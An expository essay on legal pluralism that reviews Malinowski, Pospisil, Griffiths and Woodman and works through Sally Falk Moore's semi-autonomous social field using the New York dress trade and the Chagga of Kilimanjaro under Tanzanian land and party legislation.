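# Semi-autonomous social fields and interlegality: how overlapping rules bind

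## Legal pluralism and the question of which rules people follow

Legal pluralism is the presence of two or more legal or law-like orders in the same social setting. Most people live with it, since they answer both to state law and to the rules of a family, a trade, a congregation or a club, and the same act can satisfy one set of rules and break another. In 1926, for example, the Turkish government abolished Islamic Ottoman law and adopted the Swiss civil code. Starr and Pool (1974) studied the effects and found that the order of village life had changed rather little, and that most of the population still kept to customs at odds with the code. However, Sally Engle Merry mentions in *Legal Pluralism* (1988), a survey of research on the subject, that women gradually began to take family problems to court more often.

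State law consists of the rules that a state's courts and officials can enforce. It is one kind of normative order, which is any set of rules that a group or institution maintains and backs with sanctions. Sanctions are penalties that others impose on a person for breaking a rule, such as a fine, lost business or exclusion. In the Turkish villages, the code was state law from the day it came into force, but custom often supplied the effective rule, meaning the rule that actually shapes conduct, whether or not anyone ought to obey it. Observing what the villagers did cannot settle whether they ought to have obeyed the code.

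### Legal centralism

A lawyer who looks for law only in statutes and courtrooms would probably say that these villagers had not yet caught up with the law. That description rests on legal centralism, the view that law is a single, uniform system made by the state. The legal scholar John Griffiths named this view in a 1986 essay, *What Is Legal Pluralism?*. Woodman (1998), in *Ideological Combat and Social Observation*, quotes Griffiths's summary that, for centralists, law is and should be state law, the same for everyone, exclusive of all other law, and administered by one set of state institutions. Griffiths adds that, on this view, the church, the family, the voluntary association and the business "ought to be and in fact are" subordinate to the state.

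That phrase combines a claim about what should happen with a claim about what does happen, and a person can hold either without the other. A reformer may believe that a national code should replace village custom and still concede that it has not. Griffiths complained that lawyers treat the state's claim to regulate all of social life as a description of social life.

Scholars dispute how many people ever held the centralist view. Woodman thought in 1998 that the great majority of legal theorists still accepted it. *Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, objects that pluralists wrongly accuse philosophers such as H.L.A. Hart and Joseph Raz of equating law with the state. It argues that Hart and Raz were asking what the concept of law is, and that pluralists confuse this question with empirical questions about how rules operate. The objection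 may well be fair to the philosophers, but it does not affect the factual half of centralism, which legislators rely on whenever they expect a statute to remake a trade or a village. In *Law and Social Change*, the American anthropologist Sally Falk Moore (1973) observed that some version of this expectation, with law as a tool of social engineering, was the rationale for most legislation of the time.

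### Earlier work on rules outside the state

In a 1913 book on the foundations of the sociology of law, the Austrian law professor Eugen Ehrlich placed the centre of gravity of legal development in society itself rather than in legislation, legal scholarship or judges' decisions. He argued that rules of law grow out of the internal practices of associations, and he called these rules "living law". Ehrlich did not write about legal pluralism by name, but Woodman points out that the idea follows easily from his account, because anyone who belongs to two associations lives under the living law of both.

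The German sociologist Max Weber described private organisations as having a "legal order" of their own. They typically punish members who break the rules by excluding them, which deprives them of the organisation's advantages, tangible or otherwise. They often put pressure on outsiders too. Drawing on Weber, Moore adds that a modern state may come close to monopolising the legitimate use of force without monopolising the other effective ways of making people comply.

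Weber also explained why statutes often fail in economic life. Few people will give up a profit just to obey the law unless a strong convention condemns evading it. People who trade in a market every day also know it far better than legislators and inspectors do, so they can twist a legal norm to mean the opposite of what its drafters intended. Whether a statute becomes an effective rule therefore depends partly on the people it regulates.

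Weber was writing about societies with legislatures and police. In *Crime and Custom in Savage Society*, the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski (1926) asked what made rules binding in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea, which had neither. Leading anthropologists of the day held that "savages", in the language of the period, obeyed custom automatically, out of inertia or group feeling. Malinowski objected that this did not explain why anybody would carry out a burdensome duty. He proposed to collect all the rules that people treated as binding obligations, find out what made them binding, and classify them accordingly, instead of starting from a definition of law based on codes, courts and constables.

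The trade in fish and vegetables shows what he had in mind. Coastal villages never had enough vegetables, and inland villages were short of fish. Inland people often waited on the shore for the canoes and carried the catch home, sometimes running for many miles to keep it fresh. In return, their villages supplied vegetables. Each man had a permanent partner in the other community, and neither partner could refuse, delay or give short measure. No official enforced the arrangement. A community that neglected its side risked losing a food it needed for ordinary meals and for feasts, at which custom required the other district's produce. The two communities usually depended on each other for other goods and services as well, so a default in one exchange endangered the rest. Ceremony added to the pressure, because people handed over the vegetables in a public procession, to the sound of conch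 shells, and a lavish gift brought prestige.

People did not meet these obligations willingly. Partners grumbled and accused each other, and a man who could escape an obligation without losing goods or standing did so, as Malinowski said a businessman would. The obligations were also flexible, because the size of a proper gift varied with the catch and the harvest, and people counted only wilful stinginess, neglect or laziness as a breach. Malinowski found the same kind of obligation in acts that look purely religious. A widow's wailing expressed grief and piety, but she also owed it to her dead husband's brothers and maternal kin.

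Malinowski kept the word "law" for rules that one person regards as a duty and another as a rightful claim, with a social mechanism to hold people to them. This excluded other customs, such as the rules of a game, which need little enforcement because breaking them spoils the fun, and the rules of magic, which supernatural fears protect. He predicted that reciprocity and publicity would prove to be the main binding forces elsewhere too, but his evidence came from one part of Melanesia. His method applies more widely than his prediction, because a researcher in any setting can note which obligations people act on and look for what they lose if they default.

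Leopold Pospisil, an anthropologist who worked among the Kapauku of western New Guinea, made the most sweeping claim of the four. In a 1971 book that Merry quotes, he wrote that "every functioning subgroup in a society has its own legal system", and that each system must differ in some respects from the others. Among the Kapauku, these subgroups included families, lineages and confederations of lineages, with the smaller groups nested inside the larger ones. A person belonged to one group at each level and was subject to the laws of them all, but no legal system covered Kapauku society as a whole. These laws could contradict one another, and according to an account of his theory by Children's Rights Research, Pospisil saw the same thing in Western societies, including the United States.

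Pospisil based the claim on 176 disputes. He took the law to be the principles behind decisions that people actually enforced, and he gave stated rules much less weight. In *Corrections of a Reappraisal of Leopold Pospisil*, Pospisil (2001) dates the idea to his own writings of 1952 and 1956, which called it "multiplicity of legal systems". He rejects Moore's suggestion that he had followed Weber, whom he says he read only afterwards. He also denies that he ever offered a model for all societies, and says the neat pyramid of levels reflects how the Kapauku had organised themselves. This seriously limits how far the pyramid applies elsewhere, because a trade, a congregation and a circle of relatives seldom nest inside one another as Kapauku groups did, and a person can belong to all three even if they have no common superior below the state.

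### Pluralism by recognition and pluralism as a social fact

When Pospisil returned to the Kapauku, he was surprised to find Dutch colonial administrators using his book to determine Kapauku customary law. He had recorded decisions that the Kapauku enforced among themselves. Now officials were taking rules from the book, and even where a rule's content stayed the same, the pressure to follow it came from the colonial government.

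Griffiths's 1986 essay centers on this difference. What he called "juristic" or "weak" pluralism exists when a state prescribes different bodies of law for groups defined by ethnicity, religion, nationality or region, and all of these bodies of law depend on the state. Much of colonial Africa worked this way. As Merry describes it, British and French rulers laid their own law over indigenous law and accepted custom only where it did not offend "natural justice, equity, and good conscience" or conflict with a written law. Lawyers had to decide which group a person belonged to, how someone could change the law that applied to them, and which group's rules governed dealings between members of different groups. Some educated Africans resented being subject to African law when Europeans were not.

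Pluralism in Griffiths's "strong" sense is a fact about behaviour. It exists wherever people in one social setting act under more than one legal order and the orders do not belong to a single system, whether or not a state recognises them. Turkey after 1926 had a great deal of strong pluralism, even though it had one civil code for the whole population and therefore no weak pluralism in the matters the code covered.

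Griffiths counted only the strong kind as real legal pluralism. He argued that every state has different rules for different situations, such as one law of sale for merchants and another for private buyers, and that such variety is compatible with even the most thorough centralism. Keeping the two kinds apart is also useful in practice, because officially recognised custom can be a poor guide to what people do. Merry describes Francis Snyder's research on rice farmers in the Casamance region of Senegal, where Senegalese who knew European languages explained local rules to the colonisers, who accepted the versions that best fitted their own ideas about land ownership. Snyder concluded that the result was a new form of law, a product of the colonial state, which makes it a poor record of older practice.

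Woodman disagrees with how Griffiths separated state law from other legal orders. Griffiths treated state law as doctrine, a set of statements in books, and the other orders as observable fact. But officials frequently act on the rules in the books, and where they do, a statement of the formal law also accurately describes part of social life. Woodman therefore counts both kinds as legal pluralism, calling them "state law pluralism" and "deep legal pluralism". He adds that official recognition alone does not absorb a custom into state law, because the separate order survives unless the state also destroys the ability of the people concerned to regulate themselves. This seems the better view for anyone who wants to know which rules people follow. A state can recognise a custom that few people still keep or ignore one that governs daily life, and Woodman's view leaves the effectiveness of every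 rule, official or not, to be settled by observation.

### Moore's question and Santos's question

Research on legal pluralism began in colonies and former colonies, where an observer could usually tell the European order from the local one. From the late 1970s, scholars increasingly applied the idea to industrial countries, though Merry notes that the orders outside the state are harder to see there. Michaels points out in *Global Legal Pluralism* that Europe already had plural legal orders in the Middle Ages, long before it had colonies.

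In 1973, Moore proposed applying Malinowski's broad search for binding rules to small settings inside complex societies. She called such a setting a semi-autonomous social field, meaning that it can make rules and bring about compliance but is also open to rules and forces from outside. A field need not be a tribe or an organisation. The people in it already have obligations to each other when a new statute takes effect, which helps to explain why statutes so often fail to achieve their purpose.

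The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos approached legal pluralism through people's experience of it. In 1987 he called it "the key concept in a post-modern view of law", as quoted in *Against Legal Pluralism*. His term "interlegality" refers to the overlap and mixing of legal orders in people's minds and conduct.

Moore asks how a setting regulates itself while outside rules also affect it, whereas Santos asks how several orders combine in the experience of someone living under them. In a Turkish village after 1926, a researcher following Moore would look for the people who could punish a family for ignoring custom, and study how the new courts affected their power. A researcher following Santos would study how a woman decided whether to take a family quarrel to court, and how code, custom and religion mixed in her sense of what she was owed.

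## How a social field makes and enforces its own rules

Moore identifies where a social field begins and ends by its capacity to make rules and bring about compliance, rather than by organisational boundaries such as a membership list or a payroll. A company or a union may therefore be a field, and so may an arena in which several companies and a union deal with one another, even though nobody is in charge of it. Some fields last for generations, while others, such as a committee with a single task, soon disappear.

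This definition covers more than Pospisil's subgroups. Moore suggests that he may not have gone far enough, because looser networks of people who do business together can also make and enforce rules. However, her broader definition makes the boundaries less definite. Fields connect in long chains, much as the social networks of individuals do, and Moore gives no procedure for deciding where one field ends and the next begins. One workable approach is to start from a particular rule and ask who could penalize someone for breaking it. In a trade, the answer may include people who work for several different firms.

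### Why fields are only partly autonomous

Moore thinks that a social field is rarely, if ever, completely autonomous or completely dominated by outside forces. No field inside a modern state can be fully autonomous in law, because the law of a sovereign state ranks above the rules of every group within it. Even armies and prisons, where official rules cover most of daily life, usually have an "underlife" with some independence.

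Unlike the argument about armies and prisons, which concerns what people actually do, the argument about the state concerns only legal rank. A remote settlement that officials never visit could be subordinate in law and still run nearly all of its own affairs. Such independence is rare in practice because markets, new technology, population growth and other outside forces affect a field. People inside a field also invite outsiders in when they need help against each other.

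Nearly every setting falls between the two extremes, so we learn little about a setting by calling it semi-autonomous. Moore offers no scale for measuring autonomy, and she describes the concept as a way of defining a research problem. The researcher still has to find out which matters people in the field settle themselves, which outsiders settle, and how the two are connected. Moore tried this on two cases, the Chagga farmers of Mount Kilimanjaro and the makers of expensive ready-made dresses in New York.

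### People and positions in the dress trade

Moore had worked as a lawyer for a New York firm before she became an anthropologist, but she did no fieldwork in the dress trade for her 1973 essay, later reprinted in her collection *Comparing Impossibilities*. She talked to some people involved in the trade and read some books, and her account relies on one informant with many years of close contact with the industry. This informant knew the trade from the contractor's side, so the account centres on the contractor. Moore used the case to illustrate how a field works, and it cannot show how common the practices were.

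Two kinds of business made the dresses. A jobber designed them or hired a designer, showed them to retailers and supplied the cloth, sometimes with money borrowed from a lender called a factor. A contractor ran the workshop where skilled workers cut the cloth and sewed the dresses. Some jobbers had a small workshop of their own, but a successful jobber always had more work than that workshop could handle.

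For each style, the jobber's production man decided how much work each contractor would get. He bargained over the price with the contractor's "floor lady", who supervised the workroom. She was also the main representative of the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union in the shop, and she led the workers in deciding which styles to accept, since some were much harder to make than others. When the dresses were finished, the jobber's examiner checked them against the designer's specifications. The union also employed a full-time business agent, who was supposed to make sure that both the contractor and the workers kept its rules.

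Each of these people controlled something that others needed, and each got something in return:

| Person | What the person could grant or withhold | What the person received |
|---|---|---|
| Jobber | Orders and cloth | Months of free credit from the contractor |
| Production man | A share of the work for a particular contractor | Gift dresses, favours and sometimes loans from the contractor |
| Examiner | Approval of the finished dresses | Gifts from the contractor |
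| Contractor | Workshop capacity, credit and gifts | Orders, and leniency from the union agent |
| Floor lady | The workers' agreement to a style and its price | Pay in slack periods, even during a long holiday |
| Workers | Extra hours, silence about them, and sometimes loans from their savings | Favours at other times, and pay when there was little to do |
| Union agent | Enforcement of the union contract | Whiskey, dresses for his wife and personal help from the contractor |

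Some of the rules governing these exchanges came from outside the trade, for example from labour law. The union and the employers' association explicitly set others, much as a legislature would. The rest, which Moore calls the "customs of the trade", grew out of repeated dealings between people who depended on each other.

### Why people regularly broke the union contract

The legally binding contract between the union and the association of jobbers and contractors set wages and hours. According to Moore, however, nobody could have made a profit without regularly breaking its precise terms. A design would sell at one moment and never again, so when orders came in, the shop had to make the dresses quickly, and people worked many more hours than the contract permitted. When business was slack, the contractor had to pay workers who had nothing to sew. The floor lady, who held the most favoured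 position in the shop, might be paid while she was on a cruise around the world.

The union agent knew about the extra hours, and he and the contractor understood that he would not enforce the contract strictly. In practice, the rule on hours therefore seems to have been that people worked as long as a rush required, provided the contractor looked after them in the slack season and stayed on good terms with the agent.

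The two sides did not rewrite the contract to suit the seasons. Part of the union's bargaining power came from overlooking violations, and Moore presumes that a more realistic contract would have weakened the union by leaving it fewer to overlook. If she is right, the gap between the written rule and the practice was useful to the people who were supposed to enforce the rule. A researcher who measured only how often shops broke the contract might conclude that it hardly mattered, although the agent's whole position depended on it.

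### Gifts in the form of friendship

The contractor gave the agent presents rather than a fee in return for his leniency, at Christmas and on family occasions such as the birth or graduation of a child. He also visited the agent in hospital, put him in touch with a doctor and tried to get career advice for his son. Some of the presents were dresses for the agent's wife, which the floor lady made herself or had made under her supervision. Each dress sold for about $300 in the shops, so three of them were a substantial present. Contractors often cultivated a few important production men in the same way.

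Moore calls such relationships "fictive friendships", echoing "fictive kinship", the anthropologists' term for treating someone who is not a relative as one. She suggests that fictive kinship belongs to societies that think of public life in terms of descent and marriage. Americans think of public life as voluntary, so they give obligatory and useful relationships the form of friendship. Gifts and attention flow towards people who can allocate labour, capital or business, and Moore calls this flow the "price of allocation".

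A fee ends the obligation once it is paid, while a gift creates an expectation of some return. The size and date of that return are left open, which suits a trade where nobody knows when the next rush will come. Gifts also let both sides deny that they are buying and selling. Moore remarks that one could call these gifts bribery, or moral obligations whose enforcement depends on the relationship. Whether such a custom works is a separate question from whether it can truly oblige anyone.

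Friendship can also disguise pressure. Moore briefly mentions that flattery and "sexual attentions" played a part in contractors' dealings with women in both establishments. She does not discuss how free the women were to refuse.

Later interviews support much of her description. For *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, Uzzi (1996) spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 New York clothing firms. The interviewees distinguished "arm's-length" deals, in which only money counted, from "close" relationships with people one of them called "business friends". One chief executive cut fabric for a struggling manufacturer at 40 cents a garment, although the work was worth 80 cents, because a mutual friend had asked him to help. The manufacturer signed no contract and promised no future orders. Her production manager told Uzzi that nobody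 had talked about returning the favour, because people in the trade understood that favours should be returned.

Uzzi chose the firms by stratified random sampling, so his evidence is much stronger than Moore's, which came from a single informant. However, he studied relations between firms and interviewed chief executives and selected staff. His findings are therefore more relevant to the gifts between contractors and manufacturers than to the understanding with the union agent.

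### What happened to someone who refused

A contractor who gave no presents would have broken no law and could not have been sued. But the production man could send the next style to another workshop, the examiner could send more dresses back, and the union agent could start enforcing the contract in the busiest weeks of the year. Moore says a contractor had to maintain these relationships or go out of business. She lists the penalties for breaking the trade's rules as loss of money, reputation and goodwill, and finally exclusion from the connections through which people made money.

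The same penalties applied whether a rule came from the state, the union or custom. Moore infers that people in the trade obeyed at least some laws mainly because of these penalties, since state action was usually a more distant prospect. She distinguishes legal rules from other effective rules by who could apply the ultimate sanction, and holds that both kinds can be equally effective.

Her account explains how the trade could punish people, but it includes no case of a contractor who refused to take part and was ruined. Uzzi's interviews also cast doubt on one of the penalties, damage to reputation. Reputation had a weaker effect than he expected because firms came and went quickly, the market was large, and people heard contradictory stories about each other. Some kept what they knew to themselves to avoid helping competitors. One person told him that manufacturers could "play hit-and-run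 for years" before their reputation caught up with them. A contractor seems to have had more to fear from the people he had let down than from the trade as a whole.

### Unused legal rights as bargaining counters

The union agent could do the contractor a favour only because he had the power to enforce the contract. Similarly, the contractor had a legal right to prompt payment from the jobber for finished work, but he often waited many months, in effect giving the jobber an interest-free loan. If the jobber had been free to pay whenever he liked, waiting would not have been a favour. Moore concludes that people can use legal rights as bargaining counters in their dealings with each other, and she cites Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study of business contracts for similar observations.

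The trade is "semi-autonomous" partly because state law affects it from outside, and partly because people inside it invoke that law, or threaten to, when they bargain with each other. They can use the union and the employers' association in the same way. Most laws are never used in this bargaining. Traffic laws, for instance, apply to everyone in the garment industry, but a contractor and a production man don't bargain with them. Even a relevant right is useful only to someone who knows about it and is independent and organised enough to get the state to act. For example, a worker with a right to shorter hours may be unable to bargain with it because she fears for her job.

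Griffiths (2003), in *The Social Working of Legal Rules*, builds a theory of rule-following on Moore's concept and opens with an example from his colleague Albert Klijn, who likes to travel in train compartments reserved for quiet work. If other passengers talk, Klijn waits 15 minutes or so, hoping they will get off at the next big junction. If they stay on and keep talking, he points out that the compartment is for working. This rarely fails, but when it does, he threatens to complain to the conductor, and he could not recall the threat ever failing.

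Nobody in the story has to call the conductor, but the conductor's authority gives weight to the polite request. Klijn also seems to follow an unwritten order: patience, then a reminder, then a threat. Griffiths argues that people generally follow such rules about when and how to invoke other rules. In the dress trade, one such rule was that the contractor should not press for payment too soon.

### When it pays to wait for a debt

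A small calculation with invented numbers shows why a contractor might keep to that rule even without any feeling of friendship. Suppose that a jobber owes him money, and that he would save $500 by collecting it promptly. The jobber's future orders are worth $2,000 a season to him, starting next season. He discounts them at 0.9, which means that he values a dollar next season at 90 cents today. All the future orders together are then worth:

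2,000 × 0.9 + 2,000 × 0.9² + 2,000 × 0.9³ + … = 2,000 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = $18,000

If demanding prompt payment carries a 5% risk of losing those orders for good, the expected cost is $900 (5% of $18,000). This is more than the $500 he would save, so he waits. He would demand payment only if he thought the risk was below about 2.8% ($500 divided by $18,000).

The result depends heavily on how long the contractor expects the relationship to last. In *On the Auction Block*, a history of how garment manufacturing left New York, Battle notes that one in five garment firms closed each year in the 1950s. With two seasons a year, the jobber has roughly a 10% chance of closing each season anyway. Including that chance lowers the factor from 0.9 to 0.81 and the value of future orders to about $8,500. A 5% risk of losing those orders now costs about $426, so the contractor should collect.

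If Moore's informant was right, contractors often waited anyway. Perhaps the jobbers they waited for were more stable than most. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from waiting, such as priority for the next season's work, and Moore's account suggests that contractors expected some such benefit.

Uzzi's interviews point to a more basic limitation of the calculation, which implies that cooperation should stop once both sides know there will be no more orders. One manufacturer who was moving all his production to Asia told his close contractors nine months in advance and visited them in person, but did not warn those he dealt with at arm's length. He was taking a risk, since the close contractors could have neglected his work and looked for new customers. One of them told Uzzi separately that he had kept up the quality of his work in return for the manufacturer's trust. This contractor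 denied that he was protecting his reputation, since others in the trade would have blamed the manufacturer for leaving. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the friendships Moore called fictive had become real.

### Competition and leaving the field

Battle's history describes a harsher trade. The union called the usual way of placing work the "auction block system". In 1937 its research director, Lazare Teper, illustrated it with an imaginary conversation. A jobber pays his regular contractor $1.37 a garment until a rival offers to do the work for $1.30. The jobber then telephones the regular contractor, mentions the offer and lets him finish the lot at the lower price. Jobbers often went through several rounds of this. Contractors made up the difference by cutting wages or making people work longer and harder, and owners often persuaded workers to accept this by warning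 that the shop would otherwise close.

Moore describes workers who stayed late and kept quiet in exchange for favours at other times, but if the alternative was to lose the shop, some of them may have had little choice. Teper was writing for the union, and Battle's main example is a blouse manufacturer, whereas Moore wrote about expensive dresses, so the two accounts partly concern different ends of the market. They can also both be true of the same firm. One executive told Uzzi that when business slows, a manufacturer first drops the contractor it depends on least. A jobber could treat a few contractors as friends and make the rest bid against each other for work.

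As Moore notes, the penalties she describes work on people who want to stay in the trade. They have much less effect on a firm that can leave. In late 1961, the blouse company Judy Bond, which the union had regarded as an outstanding employer, resigned from the New York employers' association and moved most of its production to two plants in Alabama. The union responded with a national boycott, which was entering its seventh year in 1968 and eventually failed.

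When a firm like this left, the contractors who had relied on it were in trouble. Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, found that close ties helped clothing firms only up to a point, beyond which they could make a firm vulnerable to outside shocks or cut it off from information outside its circle. In December 1961, Jacob Brodsky, the owner of Judy Bond's main contractor in South River, New Jersey, wrote to the union that he had reliable information that Judy Bond had been sending work to Southern contractors for the past year. His own orders had shrunk, and he was having to look for work elsewhere, mainly from non-union manufacturers.

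## What happens when state law enters a social field

Moore used the dress trade to show how a field works at one moment. She then examined how new statutes affect a field, using her 1968 and 1969 fieldwork among the Chagga of Mount Kilimanjaro, who grew bananas and vegetables to eat and coffee to sell. Their country became independent from Britain in 1961 as Tanganyika and took the name Tanzania in 1964. Its socialist government hoped that legislation would make rural life more equal.

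### Kin, neighbours and the shortage of land

Each Chagga house stood in its own garden, and the gardens lay side by side in a belt several miles wide around the mountain. Many neighbours belonged to the same patrilineage, a group of families who trace descent through men. These lineages had lost their officials some fifty years earlier, and most no longer met as a body, but small groups of kinsmen still regularly slaughtered an animal together and shared the meat. These kinsmen and their neighbours formed what Moore calls the "lineage-neighborhood complex", the field that dominated rural life.

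Its power came largely from land. In the district of Vunjo, a father was expected to give each son a plot when the son married, but no son could sue for one. A young man who angered his father, or the uncle who acted as his guardian, might not get one. Brothers also had an interest in each other's land, because they stood to inherit it if a brother died without sons, and a man forced to sell by debt had to offer it to them first. Moore remarks that kinsmen were not always sorry to see a brother in financial trouble.

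Older men also had much say over who went to school or into an apprenticeship. A farmer in debt depended on his kin and neighbours for a loan, and if he went to court over a plot that was rightfully his, his witnesses might not turn up. He could use the state courts, but he could seldom win there without the support of the people he lived among.

Population growth strengthened this hold. Moore estimates that perhaps 100,000 Chagga lived on the mountain in 1890 and about 400,000 in the late 1960s. When land was plentiful, a newcomer could easily get a plot from a lineage that wanted more men or a chief who wanted more subjects. By the 1960s the open land was nearly gone. Few men had the cash to buy a plot, and most did not want to move away, so they depended on inheritance or a gift from their fathers. The land shortage, rather than any statute, gave a man more to lose by quarreling with his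 father.

Educated men with salaries could escape some of the pressure because they had money and knew people in town and in local government, but their wives and children still spent every day among the neighbours.

### The end of freehold

In 1963 the government declared that land was a gift of God and could belong to no individual. An act that year turned all freehold (full private ownership) into leases from the government. On Kilimanjaro, most people kept living on the same plots with the same rights to use them, and they kept buying and selling land. Legally, they were now selling only the right to use it, but farmers and court staff rarely made the distinction.

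As far as Moore could tell, the act directly affected only three groups. These included tenants of the church, who received the land they occupied, and people with small, unimproved plots. In theory, the people with these plots could no longer sell them, because they did not own the land and had put nothing on it. They got around this by building a small hut and selling that.

The third group, people living on borrowed land, gained the most. Their forebears had borrowed it from another lineage, and every year they gave that lineage some beer or produce, called *masiro*, which publicly acknowledged its ownership. The lending lineage could take the land back at any time if it paid for the coffee trees, banana plants and buildings. After 1963, people said, "We do not pay masiro any longer. The land belongs to no one." Borrowers began to demand that the lenders either pay at once or give up their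 claim for good.

Suppose the trees and buildings on a borrowed plot were worth 2,000 shillings (an invented figure). Before the act, the lenders could wait ten years until one of them had a salary and could pay that sum to redeem the land. Afterwards the borrower chose when they had to pay, and they could seldom raise the cash on demand. The price had not changed, but the borrower's control over the timing was usually enough to end the loan.

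Moore concludes that a law changes society only to the extent that it changes what people can require of each other, whatever it declares about ownership. The case supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the Chagga field resisted the state. Moore also says that customary law largely governed land rights on the mountain and that the act was aimed at estate owners who exploited tenant farmers, so an act about freehold may have had little to change there. The borrowers seem to have relied less on the act's detailed terms than on its principle, which they used against their neighbours.

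### Party cells and former chiefs

At the end of 1964, the ruling party, the Tanganyika African National Union, divided the country into cells of ten households. Each cell chose a leader, whom the Chagga called the *balozi*. He was supposed to know about every birth, death, marriage, crime and quarrel in his cell, and to pass on the party's instructions. The cells were partly for security, since the army had mutinied earlier that year.

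The cell leader had to be in the neighbourhood all day, which ruled out teachers, shopkeepers and men with jobs in town, so the post tended to go to farmers with less education and fewer outside connections. It brought no power to allocate land, and people still gave the most important gifts of meat and beer to the senior men of the lineage. The post did make the leader a useful witness in the Primary Court, the local state court, so people had reason to stay on good terms with him. But the households in a cell were already connected as kin, in-laws and neighbours, and Moore describes party membership as one more tie among the several they already had.

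Moore was judging the cells less than five years after they began. In a later essay on political meetings held in 1973, she explains why officials might have judged the cells differently. At these meetings, party leaders needed only attendance, polite attention, applause at the right moments, some supporting speeches and no serious objections. They could then treat the meeting as proof of agreement, whatever people thought and however many had stayed at home. Anyone relying on the party's records would have learned little about which rules people followed afterwards, and Moore warns against inferring belief from how people behaved at the meetings.

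The government also abolished chiefship in 1963. Legislation had been reducing the chiefs' powers since 1946, and many Chagga welcomed the change. The office's formal powers went to party members from commoner lineages. But chiefly families had been richer than their subjects for generations and had educated more of their children. The new administration badly needed educated people, so relatives and associates of the former chiefs filled many important posts.

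Something similar had happened under colonial rule, when larger chiefdoms absorbed smaller ones. Families that lost a chiefship later owned butcher shops, beer shops and trucks, or became officials of the coffee cooperative. Moore infers that a legislature can abolish an office much more easily than the education, money and connections that people acquired through it. However, she gives no count of how many chiefly families kept their position, and in a later essay she says that the party was especially vengeful towards them when it confiscated property.

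### How state law gets in

The 1963 act and the party cells came from outside, through legislation and party orders. How much such measures achieve depends partly on whether people expect anyone to enforce them. In the mid-1970s, the government adopted a "land to the tiller" policy, which let people keep only the land they worked themselves. In *Customary Law in One Area of 20th Century Africa*, Moore (2015) reports that the party confiscated land from churches and sometimes from individuals. Some large landholders gave away plots for a school or a clinic to protect the rest. The limited effects she had seen in 1969 therefore did not show what the state could do once it was willing to take land.

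Enforcement can also push people away from the state. After independence, the government barred local magistrates from hearing land disputes to ensure that its own policy would decide them. It set up a special land court in the town of Moshi, far from the disputed plots, and few people took their complaints there. Families already settled many disputes among themselves, and now they had another reason to do so.

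State law also enters when people inside the field call for it. In *History and the Redefinition of Custom on Kilimanjaro*, Moore describes a quarrel that resulted from a land sale. In 1969 a farmer named Paul needed cash to finish a house, so he decided to sell what he claimed was his share of his late mother's banana garden to Antoni, a neighbour with a salary from the mission. Paul first offered the plot to his kinsmen, as custom required, and posted a notice of sale at the local court, as state law required. Nobody objected, and Antoni paid 1,500 shillings towards the price.

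Paul's kinsmen then persuaded his sixteen-year-old son, Donasia, to say that his grandfather had left the plot to him. Chagga custom allowed a man to leave land directly to a grandson in some circumstances. Meanwhile Paul's brother Jacob, who was living on the land, sued Antoni for uprooting nine coffee trees and lost. The kinsmen next went to the village executive officer, a state official, and showed him where their ancestors' bones lay in the garden. He stopped the sale because custom required the whole family's consent to sell such land. But he also told Donasia that he would have to repay Antoni's 1,500 shillings to keep the land, and Donasia did not know how he would get the money.

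The kinsmen had persuaded a state official to enforce a customary rule after a state court failed to help Jacob. Officials could also call on the lineage. In a 1967 case that Moore describes, an old widow's house burned down while her youngest son, who was responsible for her by custom, was working in Mombasa. She went to her cell leader, who went to the village executive officer. The officer told them to call a meeting of the son's patrilineage, a body with no official existence, and said he would attend. The meeting made a relative named Damiani responsible for her. When the son came home and did not pay Damiani back, Damiani sued him in the Primary Court and recovered all his costs.

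A statute can matter even when nobody calls an official, as in the dress trade. Moore thinks important legislation is often an attempt to shift people's bargaining positions within a field while leaving most other things about it alone. The borrowers on Kilimanjaro show how this can go wrong. Lawmakers who wanted to strengthen tenants against estate owners also strengthened one small farmer against another. To predict such effects, a legislator would need to know which existing bargains in the field depended on the right that the statute would change.

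Finally, people reinterpret a law until they can live with it, as the sellers of huts did. One prosperous Chagga man had bought plots in several districts for his 17 children and five wives, most of whom were in some sense divorced from him. To avoid confiscation, he gave a good banana grove to a poor widow and "adopted" her two daughters. To the party, this looked like socialist generosity. But under Chagga custom, the widow could hold the land only for her lifetime and her daughters could not inherit it, so he expected to get it back. Moore argues that describing such a case as a clash between two legal systems would distort it, because people draw on both bodies of rules within "a single working social system".

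This is compatible with her earlier distinction between rules by who could apply the ultimate sanction. The landholder needed that distinction too, because he had to know whether the party or his neighbours could take the land from him. His plan worked only if the party saw the arrangement as a gift and his neighbours saw it as a loan for life.

Such plans are riskier when made with someone outside the field. A woman Moore calls Sophia owned a house in a town about fifty miles from Kilimanjaro, and after independence she feared that the ruling party would confiscate it as a second property. She sold it to the foreign company that was renting it, which secretly promised to sell it back if the socialists lost power. By 1993 the restrictions had eased and the company was willing to sell, but not at the price from more than 25 years earlier, and Sophia could not afford the new one. The promise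 was illegal and unwritten. Her kin and neighbours might have been able to punish a Chagga farmer for breaking it, but they had no way to punish the company.

### How custom changed along with the law

Sophia kept another home because of the same policy. She lived in her mother's house on Kilimanjaro, which by custom went back to the men of her father's lineage when her mother died. They let her stay, both because they wanted to take care of her and because each of them already had a plot and was afraid that the party would confiscate a second one. A rule against large landholdings thus helped her keep a house that custom would have given to a man, although no legislator had planned this.

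Customary practice had also been changing for decades. Under Chagga law, a man needed his kinsmen's consent to give lineage land to an outsider. Between 1910 and 1920, Kinyala, who had no sons, gave a plot to each of his three sons-in-law. His kinsmen agreed, and the sons-in-law's descendants still held the land in the 1970s. In 1959 another father tried to give land to a son-in-law, and his kinsmen refused. The rule was the same in both cases, but land had become scarce, which gave the kinsmen a strong reason to use their veto. Two cases cannot show how common refusals were, though Moore also sees kinsmen becoming stricter in other evidence.

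Moore found a similar change in what people accepted as security for a loan. Early in the century, a man who borrowed a cow might hand over a daughter, whose labour and future bridewealth would cover the debt. Nobody seems to have offered land, which was easy to get and hard for an outsider to use among members of another lineage. Decades later, people used land as security for large cash loans. Farmers and magistrates told Moore that custom had not changed when she asked in general terms, but acknowledged that it had changed a good deal when she asked about details. Asking about the last few times a rule came up, as she did, is therefore a better way to learn the effective rule.

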